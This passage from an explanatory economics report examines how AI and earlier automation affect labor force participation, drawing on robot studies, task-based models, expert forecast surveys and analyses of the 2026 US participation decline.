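| Jobs lost per robot | about 6 | about 3.3 |

Local job losses from robots extended to construction, shops and personal services, where demand fell as factory workers earned less. The national effect is smaller because robots make goods cheaper everywhere and raise incomes elsewhere. It is also less certain than the local effect because Acemoglu and Restrepo had to calculate it from a model.

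About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs in exposed areas were outside the labor force, and the rest were unemployed. More people also drew Social Security retirement and disability benefits. For Chinese imports, a different shock to local factory work, the estimated share outside the labor force was similar, at 71 percent. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies cover roughly the same years and much the same kind of worker.

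If each robot eliminated six local jobs and three-quarters of the loss showed up as nonparticipation, about 4.5 people left the labor force per robot. Di Giacomo and Lerch estimate four for the longer period from 1993 to 2014, with less educated people leaving most often. They also found that younger people got more education, while older workers left permanently, mainly through early retirement and disability insurance.

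The main concern about these results is car making, because its share of employment explains about two-thirds of the differences in exposure to robots between areas. If car towns were already declining for other reasons, the results would overstate the effect of robots. But exposed areas had no unusual trend in employment or wages between 1970 and 1990, and robots outside the car industry had similar effects. The estimated loss also grew when Acemoglu and Restrepo left out the most exposed areas, which included Detroit.

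Even so, the national loss was small. If nonparticipation accounted for three-quarters of a 0.2-point fall in employment, the robots added between 1993 and 2007 lowered the participation rate by about 0.15 percentage points. The rate fell by three points, twenty times as much, between 2007 and 2014.

### Why Germany lost fewer jobs

By 2014 Germany had more than four times as many robots per worker as the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that robots did not reduce total employment in Germany, because areas with more robots gained enough service jobs to make up for the manufacturing jobs they lost. People already working in the affected factories became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new role at the same plant. Instead, the loss fell on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing. Many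 of them chose university over vocational training.

The most likely reason for the difference is how firms treated their existing workers. Elected councils represent workers in many German plants, and unions have often accepted lower wage growth in return for job security. German employers therefore had reason to retrain people and to reduce staff gradually as older workers retired. American firms could lay people off more easily, and some of those workers then retired early or claimed disability benefits.

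Germany also exported large numbers of cars and machines, so firms that cut their costs with robots could sell more abroad and keep more workers. It was closing its early retirement schemes in the same years, so a displaced worker of 58 had fewer ways to leave the labor force. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributed, and the two studies also differ in their data and methods.

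A country's labor force participation rate can rise even while automation pushes some of its workers out. In *Drivers of Labor Force Participation in Advanced Economies* (2018), Grigoli, Koczan and Topalova of the International Monetary Fund studied three decades of data and found that automation had reduced participation among prime-age and older workers. Participation among women and older people still rose sharply over the period, because they had more education, service work grew, and governments changed taxes, pensions and child care.

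### Where AI falls outside the pattern

In each of these cases, the effect on workers depended heavily on age. Telephone operators over 25, older Dutch workers and older American factory workers were the most likely to lose work or leave the labor force. Young people faced fewer openings in the old occupation but usually found work in another. Fewer older workers left the labor force in Germany, where employers kept more of them and the rules made it harder to retire.

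Education usually protected workers from machines, as it did from Chinese imports, but perhaps only because other jobs still needed their skills. Women in clerical jobs could move into higher-level jobs because those jobs were still growing in number. If AI can do much of that higher-level work too, fewer workers will be able to move up this way.

AI also affects many industries at once. Dial telephones replaced operators, who were about half a percent of American workers outside farming. Displaced workers and new entrants could move into jobs that the dial did not affect, such as typing and waiting tables. For the 62-year-old claims analyst, the closest jobs are underwriter, bookkeeper and legal assistant, and AI can do much of that work too.

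The third difference is speed. Any one city lost its operators almost overnight, but AT&T took about 60 years to convert the whole country. Dials were on 32 percent of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross expected most jobs at risk today to disappear less abruptly than the operators' did, which would give young people time to train for something else. That assumption is less safe for AI, because a firm can start using it without replacing equipment, although it may need years to reorganize its work.

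Retirements set a rough limit on how fast jobs can disappear without layoffs. If people work for about 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. On the slow path in Levy Yeyati's model, the number of workers needed falls by at most 2.6 percent a year. An employer could make almost all of those cuts by not replacing retirees, as long as young people found work elsewhere. On the fast path the peak is 8.75 percent, more than three times the retirement rate. Most of the cuts would have to come from mid-career workers, including many in their forties and fifties who are too young for a pension and have spent decades learning work that AI has taken over.

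## Would AI lower the demand for labor for good?

When AT&T stopped hiring young women as operators, other employers hired them as typists and waitresses. Participation held up because employers still needed people for plenty of work that automatic dialing could not do. If AI could do most of that work too, participation might stay low because employers needed fewer people, even if losing a job did nobody lasting harm. Participation might also fall if AI made people rich enough to stop working.

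### Three countries at 55 percent

Suppose the share of adults in the labor force has fallen from 62 to 55 percent in each of Arden, Brill and Calder, and none of the three populations has aged.

- In Arden, AI displaced many office workers over five years, and then the layoffs stopped. Employers are hiring again at good wages, but many of the displaced workers have retired, gone onto disability benefits or lost the skills that employers want. If the rate never recovers, this is hysteresis.
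- In Brill, AI does most work more cheaply than people can. Employers still offer some jobs, but the pay is so low that many adults would rather stay at home. The rate will stay low for as long as AI stays cheap.
- In Calder, AI has made almost everyone richer. Pay is high, but most families also own shares or get a payment from the government, and many people have decided they would rather have more free time than more money.

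The participation rate is the same in all three, so economists would need other data to tell them apart:

| | Arden (past layoffs) | Brill (weak demand for workers) | Calder (richer people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a given kind of worker | Normal | Low or falling | High |
| Job vacancies | Many | Few | Many |
| Income from sources other than work | Low | Low | High |
| Who is out of the labor force | Mostly people displaced years ago | All ages, including people who have just left school | Mostly people with the most other income |

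Average pay could mislead economists. Suppose nine workers in Brill earn $4,000 a month and one earns $2,000, for an average of $3,800. If everyone's pay falls by 5 percent and the lowest-paid worker then stops working, the other nine earn $3,800 each. The average has not changed, although every worker was offered less. To detect the pay cut, economists would have to follow the same people over time, or compare workers with the same age, education and occupation.

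A real country could be a mixture. If AI took over most work and the government shared out the profits, pay would be low, as in Brill, but incomes would be high, as in Calder.

### How automation changes the demand for workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo, who measured the effect of robots on American jobs, published a more general model of automation in 2018. In their model, production consists of many tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) describes two opposing effects of automation in this model. Machines take over tasks that people did, which reduces the demand for workers (the displacement effect). They also make production cheaper, which raises output and the demand for workers in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). New tasks that people do better than machines also raise the demand for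 workers.

Suppose a firm builds websites. Each site takes ten days of human work at $300 a day, and AI then learns to do four days of that work, at $50 for each day's worth.

| | Days of human work per site | Cost per site | Sites ordered | Total days of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | $3,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| AI does four days' tasks | 6 | $2,000 | 100 | 600 |
| Customers order more at the lower price | 6 | $2,000 | 150 | 900 |
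| Customers also want a new service that takes a day | 7 | $2,300 | 150 | 1,050 |

The firm needs more human work than before, even though AI does 40 percent of the original job. Customers who pay less for their websites can also spend the savings on other things, which creates work elsewhere.

If AI cost $280 for each day's tasks instead of $50, a site would cost $2,920. Customers would order hardly any more sites, and the firm would still need about 40 percent less human work. AI therefore threatens workers most when it is only slightly cheaper than they are. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* similarly argues that workers should hope AI becomes far better than people at the tasks it takes over. That argument assumes that other parts of the economy still depend on people.

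Levy Yeyati cites a study of French firms in which adopting AI raised employment on average, although the effect depended on how firms used it. This is some evidence for the productivity effect, but the job losses may come at rival firms, as happened with robots in Europe.

Falling wages can also slow automation. As displaced workers compete for other jobs, pay falls. Firms then save less money by replacing people, so they automate less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) includes this effect in a model of competing firms and finds that when enough firms compete, they still automate more than they would if they decided together. The lower pay that slows automation may also lead people to stop working.

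### The case that new jobs will appear

New occupations have replaced lost ones on a large scale before. Only 40 percent of American workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago, according to research by Briggs and Dong of Goldman Sachs described in *Humans could go the way of horses* (Edwards 2026). The other 60 percent is about 98 million of the 163.6 million people employed in October 2026. Employment has grown by about 116 million from about 47.5 million in 1940, so jobs in new occupations equal about 85 percent of the growth.

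The 85 percent figure shows that a forecast made in 1940 from the occupations of the time would have missed most of today's jobs. It does not mean that technology created all those jobs, because some new occupations are old work under a new name, and others drew workers from older occupations that would otherwise have grown.

Briggs and Dong estimate that AI could automate 25 percent of all work hours. They expect it to raise labor productivity by 15 percent and to displace 6 to 7 percent of workers as firms adopt it, based on how many jobs past productivity gains eliminated. The unemployment rate would be about 0.6 percentage points higher at its peak, or about a million people.

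That forecast assumes that most displaced workers find new jobs fairly quickly. If 11 million people lost their jobs evenly over ten years, 1.1 million would lose them each year, and an extra million unemployed at any one time would mean an average job search of about 11 months. The 0.6-point figure also leaves out anyone who stops looking for work.

The forecast is based on earlier technologies, which left people better than machines at most kinds of work. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, whose role shrank when tractors arrived. The number of horses in the United States peaked around 1920, and trucks did the new kinds of hauling that appeared after that. Likewise, new occupations will help workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than AI.

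### When AI can do the new tasks too

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Korinek and Suh define as the ability to perform every task that people can. They argue that new jobs recombine the same basic mental operations as old ones. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, was new, but it consists of operations such as deciding what result you want, reading a text and judging whether it is good enough. An AI system that can perform all the basic operations can do a new job as soon as somebody invents it.

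In their model, tasks differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them, and AI takes over the easiest ones first. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one makes up only partly for doing less of another. People can do every task, and machines can do any task that AI has mastered.

The effect on pay can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose a country has enough machines to do three times as much work as its people can, and call the wage 1 when machines can do nothing. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, meaning that they are fairly hard to substitute for one another, the model gives these wages:

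| Share of tasks that AI can do | Wage, with machines equal to 3 workforces | Wage, with machines equal to 9 workforces |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Automation raises wages at first because machines do plenty of the work they are capable of, while production still depends on people for the rest. But as AI becomes able to do more tasks, workers crowd into the few that remain. Eventually there are too many workers for those tasks, and some have to do the same tasks as machines for the same pay. In this case, that happens when the share of tasks AI can do reaches machines / (machines + workers), which is 3/4 in the middle column and 9/10 in the right-hand column.

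Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment in machines. When AI can do 75 percent of tasks, the wage is 1 with the smaller stock of machines and 4 with the larger one. Once AI can do every task, adding machines no longer raises the wage. With machines that can do the work of nine human workforces, output is ten times what people could produce alone, but the wage is still 1.

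Whether AI ever gets to 100 percent depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks are. Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

- If some tasks always remain out of reach and AI masters a constant fraction of the rest each year, output and wages rise indefinitely at about the pace of the past century.
- If AI masters all tasks within 20 years, growth is much faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
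- If AI masters all tasks within five years, the same happens sooner.
- If AI quickly masters most office work but a long tail of harder tasks remains, wages collapse and then recover after investment catches up.

On the last path, demand for workers weakens only temporarily. Participation might still not recover, because people who retired or went onto disability benefits while wages were low might not return to work.

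Societies could also reserve some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even if AI could do all work.

### Why pay might not fall as far as people fear

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that AI can do all work, but finds that workers as a group earn no less than they did before AGI. In his model, a worker's pay depends on the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. If an AI system could do the 62-year-old claims analyst's job for $2,000 a month, no employer would pay her more than that. Employers couldn't get the work done for much less, because the computing has other valuable uses, so her pay would fall to about $2,000.

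He uses a thought experiment to argue that workers as a group cannot lose. A small, representative group of workers sets up a zone without AI and produces exactly what they would have produced before AI existed. If they could earn more there than outside, the economy as a whole would produce more with them in the zone. But competitive markets already arrange work in the most productive way, so their total wages outside must be at least as high.

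The argument depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and AI companies might bid up the price of both. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of energy and other inputs.

Restrepo's guarantee is also weaker for today's workers than it seems, because it compares wages in the AGI economy with wages in one that has no computers. In the table above, too, wages never fall below 1, the level with no automation. But in the middle column, the wage is 2.25 when machines do half of all tasks, so workers in a country at that point would lose more than half their pay on the way to full automation. Wages can therefore collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's model, without falling below the level Restrepo guarantees.

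Restrepo expects some work, such as hospitality or live performance, to be left to people because the economy can grow without more of it. People who do this work would keep their jobs, but their pay would stop rising with national income. Labor's share of income would shrink toward zero as computing power grew.

Labor's share of output can fall without wages falling. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers labor's share if the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI is above 1, but lowers wages only if it is above about 3. Between those values, workers get a smaller share of a much larger output. People decide whether to work based on the pay offered, so a falling labor share is weak evidence that participation will fall.

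In the models of Korinek and Suh and of Restrepo, people supply all their labor at any wage. These models therefore cannot predict participation unless they include a wage below which people would rather not work.

### Workers who leave while others prosper

Some people might leave the labor force even if AI made most workers more productive. Leukhina (2026), in *Why AI Advancements May Push Some Workers Out of the Labor Force*, interprets rising unemployment in occupations that use a lot of AI as a short-run effect of uncertainty. To study the long run, she uses a simple model of comparative advantage in which AI makes skilled workers extremely productive at many kinds of work. They may then win jobs they used to leave to less skilled people.

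Suppose an accountant can either earn $10,000 a month advising clients or keep the books of 25 small firms. She will keep books only if each firm pays at least $400, so a bookkeeper who can handle ten firms can charge $400 each and earn $4,000 a month. If AI then lets the accountant handle 100 firms, she would do the work for $100 each. A bookkeeper who still handles ten firms would earn only $1,000, and he may decide that working isn't worth it.

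If AI also made the accountant's advice worth $40,000 a month, she would again want $400 per firm to keep books, and the bookkeeper would be no worse off. He loses only if AI helps her more with bookkeeping than with advising. He would also avoid a loss if AI let him handle 40 firms instead of ten.

The last possibility is a serious objection. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, Althoff and Reichardt expect AI to raise the pay of lower-skilled workers fastest by making their tasks simpler. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI assistant made workers 15 percent more productive on average and helped the less experienced most. But workers who produce more are not always paid more, since the price of their work may fall. Leukhina's argument is about what could happen, and it cannot show how many people would leave the labor force.

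### How far a fall in pay would lower participation

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a region where firms adopt AI and people work only if the wage is at least their reservation wage. Suppose automation lowers the region's wage from $4,000 a month to $3,600. Everyone whose reservation wage is between those amounts stops working. They don't look for other jobs because none pays enough, so participation falls without any rise in unemployment.

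The size of the fall depends on how many people are close to that point. Economists measure this with the participation elasticity, the percentage change in the number of people in the labor force when pay changes by 1 percent. Suppose it is 0.25, a value economists often use for the adult population. A 10 percent fall in pay would then shrink the labor force by 2.5 percent, or about 4.3 million people, and lower the participation rate from 61.8 percent to about 60.3 percent. At the same elasticity, pay would have to fall by about 37 percent to bring participation down to 55 percent.

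The elasticity is a poor guide to such a large fall, because economists estimate it mostly from modest changes in taxes and benefits. Mas and Pallais's estimate for job applicants suggests that many more people might leave the labor force once pay fell by about 40 percent.

In poorer countries, fewer people can afford to stop working, however low the wage. In Bolivia, Peru and Honduras, more than two-thirds of workers have informal jobs. In Montes-Rojas and colleagues' model of a Latin American economy, many of the formal workers replaced by cheaper AI move into informal work. So weak demand for labor there might lower the quality of jobs but hardly change the participation rate.

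### Working less because of higher incomes

In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar expects participation to fall over about 50 years, mainly because people will be richer. The *Wall Street Journal* asked a panel of economists, including him, whether AI would cause a net loss of jobs. Five expected a loss, eight no change and two a gain.

Chandar explains his answer with two effects. When people get richer, they can afford more free time, so they work less (the income effect). If they are richer because their pay rose, they also give up more money for each hour they don't work, which gives them a reason to work more (the substitution effect). Money from shares or government payments has only the income effect. If the claims analyst got $2,000 a month whether or not she worked, she might turn down the $4,000 job she would accept today.

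The historical evidence is mixed. People in Western countries worked about 40 percent more hours in the mid-19th century than they do now, so they have used some of their new wealth to work less. But they mostly cut their hours rather than leaving the labor force. For decades, about 90 percent of American households with children have had at least one working adult, even as the country grew much richer.

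Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) directly tested how cash affects work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. They gave 1,000 low-income American adults $1,000 a month for three years, whether or not they worked, and gave 2,000 similar people $50 a month. The people who got the larger payment were 2.0 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force and worked about 1.3 hours less a week.

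At that rate, lowering participation by seven points would take payments of about $3,300 a month to every adult. That would cost about $11 trillion a year, roughly a third of what the United States now produces. People might respond more to a payment they expected for life than to one that ended after three years, so the payment needed could be much smaller. Even so, for participation to fall to 55 percent because people preferred leisure, the country would need far more wealth and a way to share it widely.

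### What economists forecast

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people between October 2025 and February 2026 to forecast labor force participation under different assumptions about AI. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and about 3 percent of the invited experts completed it. The economists who completed it were more junior and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers.

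The survey described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robots can wash dishes as fast as people.
- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory.

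On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast for the participation rate.

| | 2030, overall | 2030, if progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
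| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The annual rate was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, when far fewer women were in the labor force.

Karger and colleagues compared scenarios to estimate AI's part in the fall. The economists expected participation to fall from 62 percent in February 2026 to 55 percent by 2050 with rapid AI progress, and to 59.2 percent with slow progress. The difference of 4.2 points is 60 percent of the 7-point fall expected with rapid progress, which Karger and colleagues describe as roughly half, or about 10 million people. The estimate is rough because a world with rapid progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

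By the same method, AI lowers the economists' overall forecast for participation in 2050 by only 0.9 points, to 58.3 percent. The Congressional Budget Office projects 62.2 percent for that year, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Most of the 3.9-point gap therefore has little to do with AI. If the budget office is right about aging and other trends, the economists' figures for every scenario may be too low.

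The economists were also very unsure. With rapid progress, the median economist saw a 10 percent chance that the 2050 participation rate would be below 45.5 percent and a 10 percent chance that it would be above 61 percent. Combining all of their forecasts, which accounts for their disagreements as well as their individual doubts, gives a range of 44.8 to 64.7 percent. That leaves some room for participation to be higher than it is now.

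They also forecast that a universal basic income would lower participation by 2.0 points, the same effect Vivalt and colleagues found, and that job retraining would raise it by 1 point if progress was rapid.

### Why experts disagree

Economists could disagree about labor force participation because they expect AI to develop differently or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues found that most of the long-run disagreement was about effects, although the economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite.

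By a rough calculation, disagreement about the effects of rapid AI progress matters more to participation forecasts than disagreement about its likelihood. The middle half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress at between 7 and 20 percent. If rapid progress lowers participation by 4.2 points compared with slow progress, going from 7 to 20 percent changes a forecast by only about half a point. But if two economists both put the chance at 14 percent, and one expects participation of 45 percent with rapid progress and the other 60 percent, their forecasts differ by about two points.

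Forecasters can also predict job losses for opposite reasons. Acemoglu and Chandar both told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI would cause a net loss of jobs. Chandar expects people to be rich enough not to need work, but Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would leave people little richer.

AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed. AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is already about the level of software ability the slow scenario describes for 2030. This makes slow progress less likely than the economists thought. It is weaker evidence for the rapid scenario, which also requires robots that can do physical work almost anywhere and AI that is as cheap and reliable as people.

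Some economists have since become more worried. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, signed an open letter calling for guardrails and more research on AI's economic effects. They warned of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution," according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

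In September, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, modeled three paths to 2030 without saying how likely each was. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports these figures:

| Scenario | Share of the economy's tasks done with AI in 2030 | Addition to GDP by 2030 | Unemployment rate in 2030 |
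|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | Little changed |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% | Nearly 12% |

In the model, displaced workers search for jobs in other occupations, so their job losses show up as unemployment. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five people who do mental work is unemployed in 2030. If many of them gave up looking, participation would fall instead.

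Faster AI progress should lower the economists' forecasts, but by a limited amount unless they also change their minds about its effects. An economist with the median views who became certain of rapid progress would cut the forecast for labor force participation in 2050 by 3.3 points, from 58.3 to 55 percent. The median economist's range for that scenario was more than 15 points wide.

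## What the data show since 2022

From early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, until late 2025, the American labor force participation rate stayed between 62.4 and 62.7 percent. Then it fell by one percentage point in seven months. In July 2026 it was 61.4 percent, the lowest since February 2021, according to Global Markets News' *More Than 1 Million Americans Have Left the Workforce* (2026). Apart from the pandemic, it had not been that low since the 1970s. By October it had recovered to 61.9 percent.

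Most of the fall in participation had simpler causes than AI, although the timing fit the lasting decline that some economists forecast, since AI improved a great deal over the same period.

### Why participation fell in 2026

In the St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation* (2026), the economist Alexander Bick divides the fall between December 2025 and June 2026 into three parts:

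| Cause | Effect on the participation rate | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| January correction to the population estimates | −0.35 points | 43% |
| Aging | −0.14 | 16% |
| Changes in participation within age groups | −0.33 | 41% |
| Total | −0.82 | 100% |

The published rate fell slightly more, by 0.9 points, because the government seasonally adjusts the national rate separately from the rates for each age group.

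The correction came from new population estimates that the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted in January, not from people deciding to stop working. The new estimates raised the share of adults aged 65 or over by 0.62 percentage points in one month, an increase that would normally take more than a year of aging, and cut the prime-age share by 0.51 points. About 84 percent of prime-age people participate in the labor force, compared with 19 percent of people 65 and over, so moving 0.51 percent of adults from the younger group to the older one lowers the national rate by 0.33 points (0.0051 × 65).

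BLS's *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* reports that the new population controls lowered the labor force participation rate by 0.4 points and added 1.2 million people to the count of nonparticipants. If the new population estimates are right, most of these people were already out of the labor force in 2025, and the published rate for that year was too high.

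Aging lowers the labor force participation rate by about 0.02 percentage points a month. Between June 2019 and June 2026 the rate fell by 1.5 points, while changes in the age mix alone would have lowered it by 1.7. After adjusting for age, Americans were slightly more likely to be in the labor force in June 2026 than seven years earlier.

Only the third part could reflect people giving up on work, and almost all of it happened in June. Prime-age participation fell from 83.9 to 83.3 percent that month, the largest one-month change since January 1968 outside the first months of the pandemic. Participation among people aged 55 to 64 fell by a similar amount, though the figures for that smaller group are often volatile.

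In January, prime-age participation was at its highest in nearly 25 years, according to Employ America's *Labor Market Recap January 2026* (2026), so the June fall returned it to about where it had been for most of 2023–25. By September it was back up to 83.7 percent, according to FRED's *Labor Force Participation Rate* (2026).

The later figures make the summer look less alarming. In November the national participation rate was 0.6 points below its December 2025 level. The correction accounts for 0.35 to 0.4 points of that drop and eleven months of aging for about 0.2, which leaves almost nothing to attribute to changes in behavior.

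### Immigration, retirement and weak hiring

Economists argued all summer about why people had left the labor force. One possible reason was that the government was deporting more immigrants and admitting fewer. When immigrants leave the country, the overall participation rate falls, because about 66.3 percent of foreign-born adults are in the labor force, compared with 61.6 percent of those born in the United States (Gioino, *Labor force participation falls to 61.5%, the lowest in 50 years*, Fortune, 2026).

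The departure of immigrants has only a small effect on the participation rate by itself. If a million foreign-born adults with average participation left the country, the national rate would fall by less than 0.02 points. For departures to lower it by 0.33 points, the foreign-born share of the adult population would have to drop by about seven percentage points, or 19 million people. Immigration would matter more if many immigrants had stayed in the country but stopped working. It also affects the age mix, because immigrants are younger on average. Lower estimates of immigration were one reason for the January correction.

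Participation among US-born adults fell from 61.8 percent in June 2025 to 60.9 percent in August 2026, according to *The Decline in the US Labor Force* (2026) from NFAP, a think tank that favors immigration. Much of that fall must come from aging and the January correction, and the comparison is between a June and an August, when some students have already left their summer jobs. Still, the figures give no sign of Americans returning to work in large numbers, even though some supporters of the immigration crackdown expected them to take the jobs that immigrants left.

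Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, thinks employers are short of workers. About 720,000 people left the labor force in June, and she argues that a fall in jobs can now mean that firms cannot find people to hire. She and her colleagues project that retirements and lower immigration will shrink the labor force by 5.9 million people between 2025 and 2032. Demographics mattered more than AI under every assumption about AI they tried.

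A shortage of workers should push wages up. PIMCO's *As Older Workers Retire, Labor Costs Ease* points out that when prime-age participation falls while wage growth slows, the likelier cause is weak demand for workers. If so, some people stopped looking because they had little chance of being hired, as Valletta's long-term unemployed did when their benefits ran out.

Only a small fraction of the rise in nonparticipants since January came from people who say they want a job, according to *Fewer Americans Are Working or Looking for a Job* (Fanzeres 2026), so few of those who left fit the usual picture of discouragement. Economists at Bank of America suspect that a stock market gain of more than 35 percent in two years made it easier to retire. Goldman Sachs economists attribute 0.1 or 0.2 points of the 0.7-point fall in the participation rate between January and July to seasonal distortions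 in the figures for people under 25.

Employ America's *The labor force participation decline is mostly aging and elderly retirement* also finds little sign of weakness. The participation rate fell 0.80 percentage points between July 2025 and July 2026. Changes in the age mix, including the January correction, account for 0.55 points of that fall, and lower participation among people 65 and over accounts for another 0.11. That leaves about 0.14 points for everyone under 65.

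The unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in July, when participation was lowest, and 4.1 percent in October, when participation had risen by half a point. If millions of discouraged people had been waiting to return, many would have counted as unemployed when they began to search, pushing up the rate. The steady rate fits seasonal noise and temporary exits over the summer better than widespread discouragement.

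### Fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI

AI's effects are hard to detect in the national participation rate because so many other things affect it. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) notes that unemployment jumped so sharply in the pandemic that the cause was clear without statistical analysis. It suggests that AI's effects may be more like those of the internet or Chinese imports, which economists could find only by comparing people who were more and less exposed.

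The best-known comparison of this kind uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, using ratings of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks, then divided the occupations into five groups and tracked employment in each group by age.

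One study found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. Employment at the firms it covered rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the group most exposed to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose 10 percent in the other three groups. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

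Firms created the gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure.

The type of AI use also mattered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used usage data from Anthropic's AI model Claude to separate occupations where it mostly does tasks for people (automation) from those where it mostly helps people do them. In occupations where automation was one standard deviation more common, employment of people aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and under 2 points for older workers. Where AI mostly helped, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

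Pay has barely responded to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between exposed and unexposed jobs, although their data omit bonuses and shares. The Dallas Fed also reports that wages in exposed industries are not falling. So far, AI has not lowered participation by pushing pay below the lowest wage people will accept.

Growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses among young people. The two most exposed groups of jobs accounted for about 57 percent of young people's employment in 2022, so an 11 percent fall in those groups reduced their total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in less exposed jobs added back about 4 percent, leaving a net loss of about 2 percent.

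### Whether AI caused the gap

Some economists think job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to decline too early for AI to have been the cause. According to a review by Brookings, a think tank, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that these postings began to fall faster than others in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT that November. They argue that the timing fits higher interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising that March, better than AI. Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern.

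Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that decline reversed the pandemic gain by about November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment in the most exposed jobs below its 2018–19 level, and the gap kept growing as interest rates stabilized and then declined.

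Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the estimated gap, which went from 17.9 to 17.8 points. This is a weak test because the sensitivity measure mostly reflects goods-producing industries and may miss how higher rates affected software and finance. The gap kept widening after rates fell, which is better evidence that interest rates are not the only cause.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared only occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap halved to about 9 points. In a sample that started later, it shrank from 19 to 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Employers may have cut back on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, such as schooling lost during the pandemic. But AI is best at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education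 may also remove part of AI's effect.

For participation, the most important doubt is whether the missing young workers found similar jobs elsewhere. The American Community Survey, a large government household survey, shows an employment gap for young workers of only about 2 points between the most and least exposed jobs from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 points at ADP's clients. The two sources agree closely for professional services, information and finance. They differ mainly in schools, health care and government, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of this. But some young people who would once have taken office jobs at private firms may have taken them at hospitals and public agencies instead.

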